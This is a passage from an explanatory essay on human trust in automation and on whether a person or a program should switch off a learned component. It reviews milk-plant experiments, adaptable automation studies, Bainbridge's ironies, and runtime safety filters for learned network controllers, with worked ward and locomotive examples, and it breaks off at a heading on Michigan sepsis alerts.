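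To judge a choice this way, researchers have to know how well the automation performs, how well the person performs without it, and which of the two the person uses as conditions change. Many experiments measure the person's trust instead. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they distinguish three ways trust can be appropriate. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the automation can do. It has good resolution if it changes when the automation's performance changes. A driver whose trust falls only from 80 to 75 out of 100 when the lens gets dirty has poor resolution. Trust has functional specificity if it concerns a particular function, so that an error in reading signs does not make the driver distrust the obstacle detector. Functional specificity matters more for someone who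 can switch off a single component than for someone who can only stop the whole machine.

### Trust and self-confidence in a milk plant

The best-known experiments used a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt one version of it for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator controls the steam by hand and can either type in each pump rate or let a program set it. The operator's aim is to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible.

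In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee reported four experiments on a plant with three automatic controllers. Operators chose between automatic and manual control and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults. Lee and his supervisor Neville Moray published this account of how operators choose in 1994.

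A simplified model of this kind is

U(t) = φ · U(t − 1) + a · [T(t) − S(t)] + b

where U is the percentage of time in automatic control during trial t, T is trust, S is self-confidence, and b is the operator's personal bias. The number φ shows how strongly operators repeat what they did in the previous trial, and a shows how strongly they respond to the difference between trust and self-confidence. Take φ = 0.5, a = 0.5 and b = 25. An operator with a trust of 80 and a self-confidence of 55 settles at 75% automatic control. If a fault cuts trust to 40, use falls to 55% in the next trial, then to 45% and 40%, and eventually approaches 35%. Another operator with the same ratings but a bias of 5 would have used automatic control only 35% of the time before the fault.

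The model predicts what operators choose but does not measure whether they choose well. An operator who always controls the pump by hand is easy to predict, even if that choice is wrong. Operators who compare their trust in the automation with their self-confidence will choose well only if both match actual performance, and there is evidence that self-confidence often does not. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews the small literature on automation that people can turn on and off. In a 1995 study by Victor Riley, people's accuracy without automation did not correlate with how much they used the automation. In a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues, people who planned routes badly by themselves were no more likely than others to use a route-planning aid.

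### Reluctance to return to automatic control

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators of the simulated plant did before severe accidents. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and the others continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automatic controller took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command, so the effort of switching cannot explain the difference. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards continuing with manual control. Operators busy with a disturbance may also have had little attention left to consider another method, or may have doubted that the controller could handle it.

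This offers only limited reassurance about a switch that people use mainly to turn a component off, because a controller that cannot work at all is much easier to notice than a classifier that misses obstacles in fog while its display looks normal. The experiment gives more direct reason to worry about decisions to turn a component back on. For example, even the ward's shifted classifier is worth using on a short-staffed night, but if the staff have already turned it off, a similar bias could keep them from turning it back on as their own performance gets worse. The instructions for restoring a component should therefore be as specific as those for removing it, and should cover problems with the fallback as well as recovery of the component.

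In his fourth experiment, John Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Distrust can therefore take attention away from other tasks even when operators don't switch the automation off. A driver who distrusts a classifier but leaves it on, and keeps checking its display, has less time to watch the track.

### The failed replication of Muir and Moray

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used the milk plant to study how trust develops. Muir had expected operators to judge a machine first by its predictability (whether they could anticipate its behaviour from moment to moment), then by its dependability (whether they could count on it to do its job), and finally by faith that it would cope with situations they had not yet seen. In their 1996 paper, they reported nearly the reverse. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally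 predictability. If this were generally true, new operators would trust a component before they had much evidence about it, and designers could plan training around that.

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports Jieun Lee's replication of the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. After at least eight training sessions, each student ran the plant under nine conditions, which combined three pump behaviours with three display behaviours. The pump responded exactly to its target, pumped 10% too much, or varied randomly around the target. Its display was accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Lee excluded data from three students who let the main vat run out of control. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists the replication as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. After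 the students first used the automatic pump, their ratings of dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability.

*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study, in which dependability also came first. The evidence against an initial stage of faith is therefore fairly consistent. The case for dependability is less secure than the 90% suggests, because the questionnaire asked students how far they could count on the pump to do its job and, separately, how far they trusted it. These questions are so similar that the answers would probably agree whatever the true basis of trust was.

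Students in the replication spent 63.9% of their time in automatic mode, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment, but they switched modes about as often (26.8 times on average, compared with 30.1). The number of switches can therefore be similar for people who mostly use the automation and people who hardly use it. Jieun Lee suggests that automation had become much more familiar since the original experiment, but also that the students may have found manual control difficult and lost confidence in themselves. Differences between the two countries' students could also have contributed.

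The students' use of automatic mode also hardly varied with the faults. It averaged 64.4% when the pump and its display were accurate, 64.0% when both varied randomly, and between 60% and 68% in all nine conditions. Three students used only manual pump control and three others only automatic. In most conditions the standard deviation was about 46 percentage points, close to the 48 that would result if 64% of people always used automatic mode and the rest never did. Almost no one, therefore, used the automation about two thirds of the time, and a system designed for an operator who does would not fit most of these students.

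People settled on a mode and stayed with it, but the experiment cannot show that they should have changed. The errors were small and affected the pump itself, so changing modes may not have avoided them. The experiment also suggests that trust alone predicts use only weakly. The correlation between the two was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. John Lee's much better fit came from a model that also included self-confidence and personal bias.

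### Preferred levels

Adaptable automation lets the operator change how much the automation does, often through several levels between fully manual and fully automatic control. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 people worked with a simulated control system and could choose among up to six levels. About 95% had a clearly preferred level, which they used more than half the time. Most preferred a level in the middle of the range. Participants seldom changed levels, and their changes were usually small.

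The advisory mode of the locomotive's classifier is a middle level of this kind. If drivers have similar preferences, many will leave the classifier in advisory mode when they should turn it off, because that feels like a sufficient response to doubt. Advisory mode may be enough for a slightly dirty lens, but in thick fog the driver may need to turn the classifier off at once.

Staying at one level is reasonable if conditions stay the same, so testing whether people adapt requires varying the automation's reliability. In one experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a simulated process with six levels of automation, which was either 100% or 50% reliable. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Most again changed level rarely and chose one that relieved them of most tasks but left the final decision to them. People using the 60%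 system had lower performance and self-confidence, while those using the 100% system showed signs of complacency. The automation's reliability during training made little difference to these effects.

Patton's review covers several experiments by Chavaillaz, Sauer and colleagues in which the automation's reliability did not affect which level of automation people chose, even when fully manual control was an option. De Vries and colleagues found that people used their route-planning aid more when it was more reliable. The difference between the tasks may explain these different results. Someone running a complex plant may keep unreliable automation on because it still does some of the work, whereas someone planning a single route can easily do it alone. Infrequent switching is therefore evidence of misuse only if the person would have done better without the automation.

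An experiment with 45 people at Oklahoma State University in 2025 produced a more hopeful result. Participants handled several tasks at once, including keeping a moving marker on target. Researchers set the level of automation for each six-minute scenario and made the automation of the tracking task 50%, 70% or 99% reliable. After each scenario, participants said which level they would have moved to if they had been in control. They consistently preferred a lower level when the system kept failing. However, an on-screen indicator had announced each failure, and participants did not have to act on their preference during a busy task. People may know that they should reduce the automation and still not do it while they are tracking a target, answering a radio and watching a row of gauges.

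### Whether having a choice improves performance

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, compared people who could choose a level of automation with people who could not. A program that was right 90% of the time helped students distinguish lines shown on a screen for an eighth of a second from lines shown for a quarter of a second, and short tones from slightly longer ones. In the first experiment, 36 students could move freely among four levels, ranging from working alone to having the program answer, with three seconds to veto each answer. In the second, the researchers assigned 32 other students either to this highest level or to a lower one at which the student answered first, saw the program's answer and could then reconsider.

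The researchers measured performance by d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of signal apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of targets the person reports, F is the share of non-targets the person wrongly reports as targets, and z converts each share into a distance from the centre of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The program reported 90% of targets and wrongly reported 10% of non-targets, which gives a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

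d′ averaged 2.84 for tones and 1.37 for lines when people were assigned a level, compared with 2.16 and 1.14 when they could choose. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people did better without the choice, possibly because attending to the options took effort, they did not recognise when they needed more help, or they preferred a less effective way of working. They advise engineers that operators may need different control from what they want.

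These averages make the comparison look stronger than it is, because the researchers did not randomly divide one group of students between choice and no choice. The averages for students with a choice also combine answers given with and without the program's help, whereas those for the assigned levels include only final answers. For lines in the task that combined both kinds of signal, students who had a choice reached 1.25 in their final answers, much closer to 1.37. The result also depends on the assigned level, so an organisation that removes the choice has to know which setting is better. Students at the high level averaged 2.27, and those at the lower level averaged 1.77.

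The figure of 2.27 is still below the program's 2.56. Students at the high level would have matched the program if they had never used the veto, so their vetoes apparently did more harm than good. Patton cites other studies in which people also made the joint result worse than the automation would have achieved alone, because they failed to recognise when its advice was right. In Thropp and colleagues' experiments the program's reliability never changed, so it always made sense to rely on it. The experiments could therefore show disuse, but not whether the students could detect a decline in reliability.

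Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) introduced faults in the study they describe in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*. At Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, they designed a simulated chemical plant that students could learn to run. In the adaptable version, the operator could assign any of four main tasks to the program or do it manually, which is close to having a separate switch for each component. In an intermediate version, the program proposed actions and the operator picked one. Other versions were fully manual or fully automatic.

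With more automation, the process stayed within its limits better in normal conditions but worse after a fault. The adaptable version did better than the intermediate one in normal conditions, as the researchers had predicted. Contrary to their predictions, it did not do better after faults or give operators a better understanding of the situation. Evidently, being able to take a task back did not ensure that operators noticed when to do so. For a learned component, this is a reason to give the operator a separate warning or a fixed rule along with the switch.

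### Recent experiments with AI aids

Patton ran three experiments on automation that people could use or leave off. People managed a simulated warehouse in the first and identified hostile ships in the other two. As in the milk plant, people used the automation more the further their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder didn't affect use, but it hadn't changed self-confidence either. In the second experiment, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the third, how hard people thought they were working affected their choice. A driver who feels comfortable in light fog may therefore see no need for help, even if already missing obstacles.

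Newer experiments have mostly studied decisions about single answers instead of a lasting on or off setting. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people chose whether to accept a simulated AI system's output or act independently in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the outputs so that accuracy was fixed for each task. Participants' choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. They revised these beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

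A slow revision can delay switching considerably. Suppose a driver thinks that the classifier is right 90% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 20 answers, 18 of them right. A dirty lens then reduces the true figure to 50%, while the driver alone is right 75% of the time. After n further answers, half of them right, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

(18 + n/2) / (20 + n)

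This falls to 75% after 12 answers, and the driver should then switch the classifier off. A driver who revises by only half as much each time needs about 32 answers. The calculation assumes that the driver learns immediately whether each answer was right.

Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. This is low functional specificity in Lee and See's sense. A driver who has seen the locomotive's sign classifier perform well may start with too much trust in its obstacle classifier, and a series of errors by one may lead the driver to turn off both.

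In other experiments, people could ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could give up either 0.1 or 0.18 points for a hint. The simulated AI was always right, so they never had to judge whether it had become unreliable. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help at the press of a button with help that arrived after users had been idle for a time they had set. Asking for a hint shows that someone is stuck, but to turn off an obstacle classifier, an operator must suspect a component that may appear to be working normally.

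### From students to trained staff and from plants to classifiers

Le Blanc and colleagues used students partly because trained operators are hard to recruit. Students in these experiments usually have a few hours of practice, work alone and cannot hurt anyone, whereas real operators have procedures, colleagues and responsibility for the outcome. Practice may also make operators readier to switch. Patton describes a 1995 study in which people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, in part because switching took them less thought. Laboratory studies could therefore underestimate how often an experienced crew would switch. However, Patton also cites work in which people who changed levels more often usually performed worse.

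Professional experience can affect trust in other ways. Jieun Lee contrasts the students' results with a study by Balfe and colleagues, in which predictability was an important part of rail operators' trust in a real automated system. The students knew that their plant was a simulation, but a rail operator cannot ignore small irregularities.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes trained crews who could intervene while an aircraft controlled itself. Crew members needed little trust to let it taxi by itself, but a test pilot could become impatient with how it taxied and take over, even though the flight test engineers saw it performing as designed. The researchers inferred trust afterwards from tests with another purpose, so their account illustrates trust more than it measures it. It suggests that experts, too, may switch for reasons unrelated to reliability. If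 a locomotive's log contained only the times when its classifier was switched on or off, yard staff could mistake a driver's impatience with slow braking for evidence that the classifier was failing.

The tendencies to repeat a habitual setting and to overrate one's own performance do not depend on how engineers built the automation, so they probably apply to learned components too. How quickly people detect faults is less likely to carry over. In the rebuilt milk plant, an on-screen score showed students how much of the milk they had pasteurised successfully, but a classifier gives no such feedback when it misses a case. The ward has about one real infection every two days, so even if staff learned each outcome immediately, collecting 12 informative cases would take 24 days, and 32 would take 64. Several nurses share those cases, so each sees too few to judge the classifier from experience.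 The ward could give them current figures, based on confirmed diagnoses, for infections missed with and without the classifier, so that they do not have to weigh vague trust in the program against untested confidence in themselves.

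## Whether a person or a program should hold the switch

People tend to keep their usual setting and are slow to revise their opinion of a component, so a designer might prefer to let a program operate the switch. Researchers call this adaptive automation, and they call it adaptable automation when an operator controls the switch. A program can act within milliseconds at any hour, but it reacts only to what its designers chose to measure.

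### The case for a person

A person may know something important that no monitor measures. When alerts suddenly increase on the hypothetical hospital ward, the nurse in charge may know that the laboratory has a new analyser, or that an infection is spreading through the building. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, similarly supports keeping people in highly automated plants because somebody has to handle events that the designers did not foresee.

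This knowledge helps only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose the ward has 20 weeks with 30 or more alerts over many years, of which 15 follow a shift in the data and 5 follow a real outbreak. A program that switches the classifier off at 30 alerts is wrong in the 5 outbreak weeks. A nurse who first checks the confirmed infections might recognise 4 of the outbreaks but mistake 2 of the shifts for outbreaks, and so be wrong in 3 weeks. If the nurse mistook 6 shifts for outbreaks, they would be wrong in 7 weeks, and the program would do better unless switching the classifier off during an outbreak is much more harmful than leaving it on after a shift.

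A person can also judge how well the fallback would work. The nurse knows that two colleagues are ill tonight, which a program that monitors only the classifier cannot take into account. But people often misjudge how well they would do alone. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, studied a classification task in which either a person or a more accurate AI system could handle each case. The two together did better than the AI system alone only when the AI system chose which cases to pass to people. When people chose, they delegated badly because they misjudged what they knew. Dislike of algorithms was not the cause, since participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy when they were given one. These choices concerned single cases, but a nurse deciding whether the ward can manage without its classifier needs the same self-knowledge.

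Accountability is another reason to give a person the switch. O'Hara and Higgins argue that some functions have consequences serious enough to call for human judgement, and a nurse can explain a decision to a patient's family or an inquiry. If a program holds the switch, people are still responsible, but much of the responsibility moves to whoever set the threshold, perhaps years earlier and without knowing the ward. A person on duty may also be responsible without having the means to meet that responsibility, which is part of a well-known argument about automation.

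### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where engineers automate the ordinary work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong. Because the automation usually works, that person gets little practice. Yet they need more skill than an ordinary operator, because they take over when the process is behaving unusually. Someone out of practice may overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or their own actions.

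A good decision also depends on knowing what the process has been doing, which takes time to learn. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to intervene suddenly has no time to do this. Bainbridge describes this job as very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities it requires.

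She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. She bases her argument on earlier research and examples and does not test it, and the colonoscopy studies leave the size and speed of any loss of skill uncertain.

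Lack of practice is a stronger reason not to use a person as the fallback than not to let a person hold the switch. Pressing a button takes little skill, although knowing when to press it takes more. If a program switches off the ward's classifier, the same unpractised staff still have to find the infections, and they may have less warning. Giving the switch to a program avoids relying on unpractised staff only if another program takes over the work.

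### The case for a program

Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. The locomotive's driver, for example, needs about six seconds to notice a failure, decide and press the switch. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but calls for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. A program's faster response helps only if its decision is correct, and waiting for several alarms before acting uses up part of the time saved.

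A program can also monitor a system for longer than a person can. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm has to monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

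This is particularly difficult when the monitor is itself a learned component. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a learned filter that blocks a robot's unsafe actions but can become unreliable when camera images differ greatly from its training data. The paper recommends that the robot then halt and request human help. This works if halting leads to a safe state, as it does for a robot moving blocks.

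Another advantage of a program is that it responds in the same way to the same readings, so engineers can test its behaviour in advance. A driver may switch the classifier off early one day and late the next. The drawback of this consistency is that 50 locomotives with the same badly chosen threshold will all keep their classifiers on in the same fog, whereas 50 drivers probably would not all make that mistake.

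### A learned controller with a tested default

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early example of automatic switching for online video. A video player downloads a film in chunks of about four seconds and chooses a picture quality for each. If the network cannot deliver that quality in time, the film stops. A learned controller called Pensieve makes this choice, and the default is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored. The rule had performed well on many kinds of network.

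The researchers scored each viewing session with the formula

score = Σ R_n − μ · Σ T_n − Σ |R_(n+1) − R_n|

where R_n is the data rate of chunk n, T_n is the time the viewer waits for it, and μ is the penalty for waiting. The last term penalises changes in quality. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, set μ at 4.3 for the same controller, with rates in megabits per second. Suppose the network slows to 1 megabit per second when the player has six seconds of video stored. Another chunk at 3 megabits per second takes 12 seconds to arrive, so the viewer waits for six and the chunk scores 3 − 4.3 · 6 = −22.8. Dropping to 0.75 megabits per second avoids the wait and scores 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5.

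Rotman and colleagues tested three signals for switching to the default. The first was whether recent network speeds looked unlike the training data. The second was disagreement among five controllers that differed only in their random starting values, and the third was disagreement among five estimates of the controller's expected future score. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, the program switched only after several suspicious results in a row, three in the case of unfamiliar network speeds.

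The researchers used six sets of network data, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. They trained a controller on each set and tested it on all six, which gave 6 matching and 30 mismatched combinations. They adjusted the thresholds so that all three signals reduced performance equally in matching conditions. In those conditions, the learned controller always beat the default, and the versions with automatic switching performed between the two. In mismatched conditions, the learned controller usually did worse than the default and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

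All three signals improved the average, median and worst results in mismatched conditions. Checking for unfamiliar network speeds gave the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement about the expected score produced the highest single result, possibly because it let the learned controller continue in unfamiliar conditions that it could handle. Disagreement among the controllers worked badly, averaging below random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained controllers can learn different but equally good strategies. They then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold has to allow for some disagreement and the program misses real problems.

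This was a favourable case for automatic switching. The default was a program, so it could take over at once and nobody had to regain a lost skill. Each check took between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds, while the video player selected a quality level only every few seconds. A needless switch only made the picture worse. The published rule covers switching to the default but not switching back, which would need its own test.

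### Correcting a controller instead of replacing it

Later systems often leave the learned controller on and change only its risky actions. Hè and colleagues look for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several conventional methods. They measure the gap as

R(e) = J(best conventional method, e) − J(learned controller, e)

where J is the performance score in conditions e. If the network fails and every method does badly, the gap is small. Like the ward's comparison, this measures the component against its fallback under the same conditions.

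The search found conditions in which three learned controllers lost 43% to 64% of their achievable performance. One of them, Sage, controls how fast a computer sends data. On a fast link that occasionally lost data, it slowed down so sharply that it delivered 94% less than a conventional method. The researchers derived rules from such cases. The rules make a controller somewhat more cautious or aggressive when certain measurements cross a threshold, and otherwise leave it alone. The first set of rules closed 85% of the performance gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for a controller that assigns jobs to servers. People can read and check the rules, but they may not cover weaknesses the search missed.

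*SafeSABR* (2026) applies a similar correction to video over satellite links. If the learned controller requests a rate that the link probably cannot support, a program lowers it to the highest rate that passes a safety check, or to the lowest available rate if none passes. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tests a stricter program that also checks for warning signs such as little stored video. The added checks reduced the share of severe sessions from 12.33% to 11.01%, but they also lowered the quality score by about 1% and raised the share of corrected requests from 11.26% to 12.48%.

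Some systems switch in response to predicted danger rather than uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design by Musau and colleagues in which a program calculates the states a machine could soon reach and passes control from the learned controller to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This method could let a learned component keep running in unfamiliar but harmless conditions. However, it needs a sound model of how the machine moves, and hospitals have no comparable model of their patients.

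### Experiments on who makes the change

Most direct comparisons of people and programs concern another use of the switch, turning automation on to relieve a busy person. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran two experiments for *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006) and analysed data from 36 students in each. The students managed fuel levels, watched gauges and kept a moving circle on a target, a task that a program could take over.

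In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and a program calculated an engagement index from the strength of three types of brain wave:

E = 20 · beta / (alpha + theta)

It updated the index every two seconds and switched the target task between manual and automatic control when the index moved away from the student's normal level. In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar to automate the task for ten seconds. Each experiment also had a control group whose members received another student's schedule of switches and could not affect it.

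Students who switched the automation with the space bar rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for students who received the same switches without choosing them. The space-bar group also had a higher error in managing fuel, at 183 compared with 128. The automation was equally available to both groups, so the extra workload probably came from deciding when to use it and pressing the key. Bailey and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that the brain-driven group's workload was 58.6, about 20% lower than the space-bar group's. The brain-driven and space-bar groups did not differ significantly in performance or situational awareness.

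The ten-second limit makes this a poor model of an ordinary switch, because keeping the task automatic for a minute took six presses. The researchers also did not randomly assign students to the experiments. Students who switched more often tracked the target less accurately, but they may have asked for help because they were already doing badly.

Results differed for professional pilots. In *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human–Machine Systems*, Hancock (2007) gave 32 experienced pilots similar tasks and compared four ways of automating the tracking task. The system automated it alone, the system automated it unless the pilot refused, the system needed the pilot's approval, or the pilot started the automation. Tracking performance under fully automatic switching differed from performance under the three methods that involved the pilot. Hancock concluded that performance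 was better and perceived demand higher when the system controlled the choice, and pilots reported more fatigue. Letting a program hold the switch may therefore improve immediate performance but make the work more tiring.

Sauer and colleagues (2012) compared three forms of variable automation in a simulated process plant. For each of the 36 participants, the automation changed either after certain events, when the participant's performance fell, or when the participant chose to change it. After three hours of training, participants worked for four hours, partly in loud noise. No form clearly produced better performance, but with about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those with performance-based switching reported the most workload,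 fatigue and anxiety.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of variable automation and found that, on average, it improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5, compared with manual control or fixed automation. Johnson counted both program-initiated and user-initiated changes as adaptive, so these averages do not settle who should hold the switch. Switching in response to the person's state had the strongest effects, and switching in response to poor performance had the weakest and least consistent. None of the studies measured long-term skill retention, so they offer little evidence on Bainbridge's argument.

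### The US Army handoff study

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute sessions, doing four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. A program could take over any of the tasks. Its target score was 80% on most of them, slightly better than a beginner's, so automating everything was not always the best choice.

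Handoffs in the study depended on estimated workload, not on a failure of the automation. A model calculated the workload of each combination of tasks, and the program responded when the total became too high or too low. In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest that the aviator automate a task or take it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced condition, the program made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. The display was either opaque, showing only the switches, or transparent, with an extra panel showing the estimated workload and thresholds.

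Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions about the overall situation, the score rose from 0.70 with forced handoffs to 0.85 with voluntary ones on the opaque display, and from 0.57 to 0.82 on the transparent one. Part of this gain may come from the questions, since one asked which tasks the program had recently handled, and someone who operated the switches can remember that more easily. Scores for noticing the immediate state of the display were somewhat lower with voluntary handoffs.

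The aviators also spent less time watching tasks that the program was handling. For the fuel task, the share of viewing time fell from 18% to 12% on the opaque display and from 33% to 14% on the transparent one. Their ratings of trust hardly differed. Vogl and colleagues interpret the drop in viewing time as better-calibrated reliance, meaning that the aviators' use of the automation matched their trust in it more closely. But the automation's reliability never changed, so the study cannot show whether they would have relied on it less if it had become less reliable.

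Vogl and colleagues also conclude that transparent displays raised workload, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for demanding flights. Their statistical analysis found a clear difference between the displays, but several of their published averages favor the transparent display. Multitasking efficiency was 0.76 to 0.83 with the transparent display and 0.62 to 0.64 with the opaque one, and the aviators' own workload ratings were nearly the same. The result for voluntary handoffs is more convincing because the averages agree with it, but it compares a person who decides with a person who has no say, and most practical designs lie between these.

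### Sharing the switch

Three arrangements divide authority between the person and the program. They differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement for switching off | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The program proposes and the person consents | The component stays on | A busy or absent person leaves a failing component in use |
| The program acts unless the person vetoes | The component goes off after a time limit | A false alarm removes a useful component |
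| Either can switch off, but only a person can switch on | The component goes off if the program detects a problem, and stays off | It may stay off long after the problem has passed |

Since people tend to keep the current setting, the choice between consent and veto can matter more than the wording of the message. Consent also depends on the person noticing the request. In Hancock's study, a visual-only warning caused particular difficulty under the consent procedure when the automated task was displayed in the centre. A veto needs a time limit that leaves enough time both to judge and to act. In the rail yard's fog, the driver could have 10 of the 13 available seconds to object.

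Letting either the person or the program switch a component off reduces missed failures but increases needless shutdowns. If a driver overlooks 40% of a classifier's failures, a program overlooks 20%, and their mistakes are independent, both overlook only 8%. But if the driver switches the classifier off needlessly on 5% of days and the program does so on 10%, it is switched off needlessly on 14.5% of days. The 8% figure is optimistic, because a driver who knows that a program is monitoring the classifier may watch less carefully. The arrangement suits components with a good fallback, but it is a poor choice for automatic emergency braking, which may be more dangerous off than on.

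In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), seventeen students controlled water levels in a simulated system while watching gauges, a task that a program could take over. Overall performance was best when the program switched the automation on after performance fell in both tasks and the student switched it off. However, this result depended on heavy use of the automation, and students more often responded to gauges that the program was already handling. In a second experiment, a signal prompted the student to make each change, and these errors were less common than when the program switched the automation on by itself. Asking people to press the switch may therefore help them remember which mode the system is in.

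### Time, information and harm

If a person will review the alarm in any case, the remaining question is what the component should do until then. The program should switch it off first if

p · h · t > (1 − p) · c

Here p is the probability that the component is now worse than its fallback, h is the extra harm per unit of time from leaving it on, t is the time the person needs, and c is the harm from a needless switch-off before the person reverses it. The rule assumes that the person reaches the right answer.

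Suppose an alarm on the ward is right with probability 0.30 and a nurse needs a day to check it. Leaving a shifted classifier on loses 5.75 units a day. Switching the classifier off needlessly loses about 52 units, 50 for switching it off and back on and 2 for the day without it. The expected loss from waiting for the nurse is 0.30 · 5.75 · 1, or about 1.7 units, while the expected loss from a needless switch is 0.70 · 52, or about 36 units. The program should therefore ask the nurse and wait for an answer.

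For the locomotive, suppose that leaving a failing classifier on does an expected 1 unit of harm per second, that a needless switch also does 1 unit, and that the driver needs six seconds to act. With the same 0.3 probability that the classifier is failing, the expected harm is 1.8 units from waiting for the driver and 0.7 from switching needlessly, so the program should act first. If a needless switch caused a violent jolt and did 5 units of harm, its expected harm would be 3.5 units and the program should wait.

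Whether the person or the program should hold the switch depends partly on what the person can see. If the driver sees only the monitor's reading, asking for consent only delays the same decision. If the driver can see the track and the monitor is hardly better than chance, as two of the three monitors in the runway test were, the program should advise and leave the decision to the driver. The person taking over also needs time. Switching off a pilot's automation without warning can be more dangerous than leaving it on for another ten seconds, even if the program is right about the fault.

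In some systems, a person cannot react in time and the monitor is not good enough to act alone. Sharing the switch between them cannot solve this, but designers can slow the machine down or restrict where it operates until either the person or the monitor can act in time. Bainbridge is stricter about processes that can fail within seconds, and says nobody should build one if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

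## Records from hospitals, air traffic control and cars

Researchers in a laboratory know exactly how reliable the automation is, but hospitals, air traffic controllers and drivers seldom know this when they switch a system off, and they seldom publish what happened next. The fullest public records concern a sepsis model in Michigan, an altitude warning on Guam, lane warnings in American cars, and programs that mark polyps during colonoscopy. The sepsis model and the polyp programs are learned components, the altitude warning followed written rules, and the lane warnings may be either.

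### The sepsis alerts in Michigan

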